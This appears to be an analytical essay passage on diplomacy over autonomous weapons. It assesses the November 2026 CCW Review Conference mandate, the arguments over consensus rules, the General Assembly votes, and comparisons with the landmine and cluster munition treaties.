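
### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty went into the conference with two plans. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, then suggested a slower timetable in a draft mandate, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair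 proposes*).

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Once talks got going, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed. (Drafters put square brackets around text that is still in dispute.)

| When | Wording under discussion |
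|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments"; all in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
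| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority gave up the binding protocol hoping to win over Russia and the United States, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In March, Varella had asked for a decision to launch negotiations on an instrument "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons. The last round of changes removed both the negotiations and the prohibitions.

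Løvold relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, because the final talks were closed. He is also not neutral, since he ends by telling states to pursue rules elsewhere. He blames Russia and the United States together in his headline, but Russia is the only state to which he attributes specific objections in the last hours. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in the New Indian Express, confirms the change of verb. Thöni told AFP that "some countries" had objected to "negotiate", without naming them.

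The result was not very surprising. After the joint statement of September 2025, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had warned that Russia, the United States or others would quite likely veto negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

### The case for consensus

Thöni presented the outcome as a start. He said states had agreed to begin drawing up an international instrument over the next two years, and that this work should determine which weapons the law forbids and which it could regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a watered-down mandate with no clear path to a binding instrument.

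The successive mandates give Thöni some support, since their wording moved from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument". The 2021 decision already used the verb "elaborate", but the group now has something more definite to elaborate. But the change took five years, and any party can still stop the instrument from becoming binding.

Defenders of the consensus rule argue that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations. Robert in den Bosch told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that the CCW lets states with different security interests and technology deal with one another directly, and that the agreed report proved the Convention's value. The United Kingdom called the Convention "uniquely suited" to the subject, and China supported developing rules within the CCW. Russia called it the best possible platform and said that taking the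 issue elsewhere would be counterproductive, but also that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In 2024, Varella had quoted a more cautious version of the argument from Brazil, which valued the participation of all major stakeholders but would not accept it as an excuse for delay.

Acheson answered in May 2023 that most disarmament law did not come about this way. Governments worried about human suffering wrote most of those laws with campaigners and the ICRC, and the laws then affected how states developed and used weapons.

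However, the CCW's Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before they had come into general use. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* still treated the 2026 conference as a chance to launch negotiations on another protocol. The laser ban shows that requiring consensus does not always block new rules, though the major military powers had to accept that ban too.

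Varella is right that a few states can block what most want. She is also right about the direction of the changes, since the late edits of July 2022, September 2026 and November 2026 all suited the states that wanted fewer commitments. But her words "always" and "dictate" go too far, because Russia failed to remove the NGOs in July 2022 and the narrower definitions failed in September 2026. The objectors are also not a bloc of heavily militarised states, since France and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, endorsed the call to negotiate.

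Her claim about national interests is the hardest to test. Delegates at the Review Conference said the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing him to accept any negotiations. That could have been a tactic or the truth, and an observer in Geneva would see the same behaviour either way.

The majority also accepted the weak mandate, though any one of its members could have blocked it. They may have preferred two more years of talks with Russia and the United States to a stronger text without them. Whether that was the right choice depends on what a treaty negotiated elsewhere could achieve without those two countries.

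## Her case for a binding treaty and the talks held outside the CCW

In September 2024, Varella called on states to have the UN General Assembly launch treaty negotiations that year, even without Russia and the United States, because a small group cannot block a decision there. By March 2026 she was asking the CCW to launch them instead, though her reasons for wanting a treaty had hardly changed.

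### The argument

Varella never sets out the whole argument in one place, but her editorials from 2024 to 2026 add up to roughly this:

1. Automation and AI are already harming people in war and policing.
2. Existing law does not say exactly what human control over a weapon means or how to achieve it.
3. Company terms and voluntary declarations cannot replace law.
4. Delay benefits the states that develop autonomous weapons and the companies that profit from them.
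5. States should therefore negotiate a binding treaty now.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a treaty would change what those states and companies do. Varella mostly takes this for granted, though it is hard to defend if those states refuse to join.

She wants a treaty that adopts the campaign's two bans, on systems without meaningful human control and on those that target people, and regulates all other autonomous weapons. A drone that searches for people by their body heat and attacks them would be illegal however well it worked. The radar-hunting munition described earlier could remain legal, with limits on where and how long it operates. A drone whose pilot picks every target on a screen is not an autonomous weapon, so the treaty would not cover it.

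Her rhetoric sometimes goes further than this. In *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Varella (2025) asks for an instrument "prohibiting autonomous weapons", which sounds like a ban on all of them.

The same editorial gives two arguments for the ban on targeting people. The ICRC said an explicit ban would be clearer for militaries and developers, and would do far more to protect people whom the law shields from attack. Stop Killer Robots said nobody could build software that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians. The ban doesn't need so strong a claim, since frequent mistakes would justify it even if perfect software were possible in principle. A surrendering soldier is protected and a civilian who joins the fighting may not be, so whether someone may lawfully be attacked can depend on behaviour that a sensor easily misreads.

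### Lavender, Anduril and Anthropic

Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, is Varella's main example of harm that is already happening. Varella correctly calls it a decision support system and says it was instrumental in killing thousands of civilians in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the software rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently.

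On either account, people approve the targets and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Lavender is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the treaty Varella wants could leave it in use. If the officers are right, Lavender is better evidence for her second premise, because it suggests a human can be formally in charge and contribute almost nothing. A rule that required only human approval would allow a 20-second check.

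Varella partly recognises the gap. In May 2025 she asked people working on autonomous weapons to also take account of AI that identifies, tracks and deports people. The UN now has separate talks where Lavender would fit better. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva that June, the first UN gathering on military AI in general. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions.

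The American weapons company Anduril announced in early 2025 that it would build a $1 billion plant that could "eventually produce tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons each year". This is the company's forecast of its own capacity, and the phrase could include surveillance drones as well as weapons that choose their targets. The plan shows that Anduril expects large orders, but not that it gains from the delay. A two-tier treaty might allow much of what it makes, and Belgium told the GGE that the arms industry wanted clear rules.

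In her February 2025 briefing, Varella also mentions that Google had removed from its website a pledge not to use AI for weapons. This is better evidence for the third premise than the factory is for the fourth, because it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows the same problem in more detail. Anthropic did not allow the use of its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude, which raised concerns in the Pentagon that the company might try to restrict that use. The Pentagon then reportedly asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes".

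On 27 February, three days before the GGE's March session, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract, under which its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". She could have said more about this condition, because the clause forbids nothing unless a law, regulation or policy requires human control. Varella says such a law is missing, and the Pentagon's directive refers instead to human judgement, which may not be the same thing.

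The dispute is weaker evidence about weapons, because it concerned what Anthropic would permit and Varella does not identify any autonomous weapon that ran on Claude. A treaty would also have given Anthropic little legal help unless the United States had joined it.

### Would smarter weapons spare civilians?

In March 2025 the United States delegation told the GGE that autonomous technology could make weapons more precise and less dangerous to civilians. It argued that if a computer's decision on a battlefield saves lives, using the computer is more ethical than letting civilians die. It warned against favouring "the dumb weapons of the past".

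Varella answered that experts had called the advice of language models sold to militaries "worthless". She added that supporters of drones had also promised precision, yet drone strikes had killed thousands of civilians. She cited Lavender again and pointed to facial recognition as proof that AI systems discriminate. She found the US position especially worrying because the government had just fired its top military lawyers.

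The American claim and Varella's examples could both be right, since the claim is about what autonomous weapons could do and her examples show what people have done with other technologies. A drone's missile can land exactly where the operator aims it and still kill a family because the operator misread the video. Better aim does not correct a bad choice of target, and with autonomous weapons a machine makes that choice.

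But a death toll in the thousands does not show that drones are worse than artillery or piloted aircraft, because Varella does not compare them in similar attacks.

Precision can also lead to more attacks. Suppose an older weapon kills two civilians per strike and a newer one kills one. If commanders carry out 300 strikes with the newer weapon instead of 100 with the older one, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. The US argument covers only the individual strike, not how often commanders will use the weapon.

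Varella's other examples are less relevant. A language model's bad advice is weak evidence about a sensor that recognises radars. Facial recognition is relevant to weapons that identify people, so that example supports one of her two bans more than it supports rules on other weapons.

The United States also offers no data in the remarks she quotes, and its ethical argument is conditional. Seven months earlier, it had opposed a draft requirement that the effects of these weapons be predictable and reliable. A military would need to demonstrate both before anyone could trust a claim that the weapons would save civilians.

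The precision argument counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but much less against Varella's recommendations, which would let states keep a more accurate radar-hunting munition. A future weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than human soldiers do would be harder for her to address. She would have to defend the ban on targeting people mainly on ethical grounds, by arguing that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

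### The regional conferences

In May 2025, Varella listed eight international and regional conferences held outside the CCW since early 2023. Five of them dealt specifically with autonomous weapons.

| Place | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica | 23–24 February 2023 | Communiqué calling for treaty negotiations |
| Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago | 5–6 September 2023 | Declaration by CARICOM, the Caribbean regional bloc |
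| Manila, Philippines | 13–14 December 2023 | Varella names no joint text |
| Freetown, Sierra Leone | 17–18 April 2024 | Communiqué from a conference for ECOWAS, the West African bloc |
| Vienna, Austria | 29–30 April 2024 | Chair's summary, with the support of 40 delegations |

The Costa Rican communiqué called for a treaty that both prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023* (2023). None of the regional texts is binding, and Russia and the United States belong to none of the three regional groups. The meetings mostly helped supporters to organise. For example, a group of African states joined the call to negotiate in March 2026, although Varella does not link this to the Freetown conference.

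The other three events were about military AI more broadly. Two were summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, the second of which ended with a "Blueprint for Action". The third was the first plenary meeting of the countries behind the US-led political declaration. Varella counts all three as signs that discussion has moved beyond the CCW, but they belong to the voluntary approach that she considers inadequate.

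They also complicate her account of who is on which side. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, but she lists it among the "heavily militarised states" that have consistently blocked treaty negotiations. Australia is on the same list, although three months earlier she had named an Australian diplomat among those helping the Chair with the draft text. Both countries fit SIPRI's findings better than they fit Varella's list. SIPRI found that states weigh many factors but rarely express them in the multilateral debate, so the debate can falsely look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

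### The General Assembly's resolutions and consultations

Varella values the General Assembly because it decides by majority vote, includes nearly every state, and can discuss issues beyond armed conflict, such as policing, human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups. More than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW and so have no vote there. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, a point states were still disputing in the GGE the following year.

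States vote on a draft resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again in the Assembly's plenary. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
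| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW's elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The committee figures come from three Stop Killer Robots announcements: *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2025 plenary vote comes from the UN General Assembly record. A United Nations press release confirms the 166 votes in favour in the 2024 plenary, and the full count for that year comes from SGI (2024), a Buddhist organisation that supports the campaign. The 2023 plenary figure comes from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. For 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, apparently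 in the First Committee.

Support has been high and fairly steady since 2023. SGI described the 2024 result as an increase in support. The plenary count rose by 14, but the committee count fell by three. According to the forum post, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes between the two stages in 2024. Such changes may reflect attendance more than changes of position.

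Varella had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty in September 2024, but the resolution that 166 states supported three months later did not include one. Its modest content probably helped it pass so easily.

It did produce the New York consultations of 12–13 May 2025, which Varella previewed five days earlier. She hoped they would cover subjects missing from the GGE, including a ban on weapons that target people, and build political will for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists first-day speakers from the UN's human rights and humanitarian offices, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Russia, a leading opponent of a treaty, also spoke. More people could speak at the consultations, but they were informal and could not start negotiations.

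### From the Assembly back to the CCW

Varella changed her request after the Assembly did not act on it. In February 2025 she asked for negotiations without naming a forum, and told states to welcome the New York consultations. In March 2026 she asked the CCW's Review Conference to launch the negotiations itself.

She does not explain the change. It may have been tactical, since by then many more states were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text and the conference was only eight months away. But it is hard to reconcile with her 2024 claim that a small minority will always dictate the rules at the CCW. The November 2026 mandate contained no commitment to negotiate, which was closer to that prediction than to her later request.

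Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, suggested a way around the consensus rule without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, a conference open to every state must follow. A majority is 65 parties, and the campaign counted 66 supporters that month.

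That margin is thin, and a state willing to negotiate by consensus may not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still had a veto over the final text.

The General Assembly offers a clearer way around a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later.

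### A treaty without the main military powers

A majority can adopt a treaty but cannot make the minority join it. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures at the Review Conference. A treaty without them might mainly restrict states already willing to restrain themselves.

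Supporters of negotiating outside the CCW respond by citing the treaties on landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. The CCW's parties tightened their landmine rules in 1996 but did not agree on a ban. Canada then led negotiations among willing states, which adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. A similar process started by Norway produced a convention on cluster munitions in 2008. More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty and more than 110 joined the cluster munitions convention, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither.

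Both treaties seem to have influenced some governments and companies that they did not bind. In 2014 the United States decided to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, though it reversed that policy in 2020 and restored it in 2022. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate. Varella needs to show that a treaty on autonomous weapons could have a similar influence on those outside it.

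The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of that influence. Russia has used both kinds of weapon there, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Even committed members may leave if they think a neighbour's weapons threaten them.

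Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than landmines, because militaries expect a great deal from them, whereas many had already decided that they could manage without mines. Violations would also be harder to prove. An anti-personnel mine is itself a banned weapon, but a drone's wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or software chose the target. A treaty would therefore need rules on record-keeping, which would bind only the states that joined.
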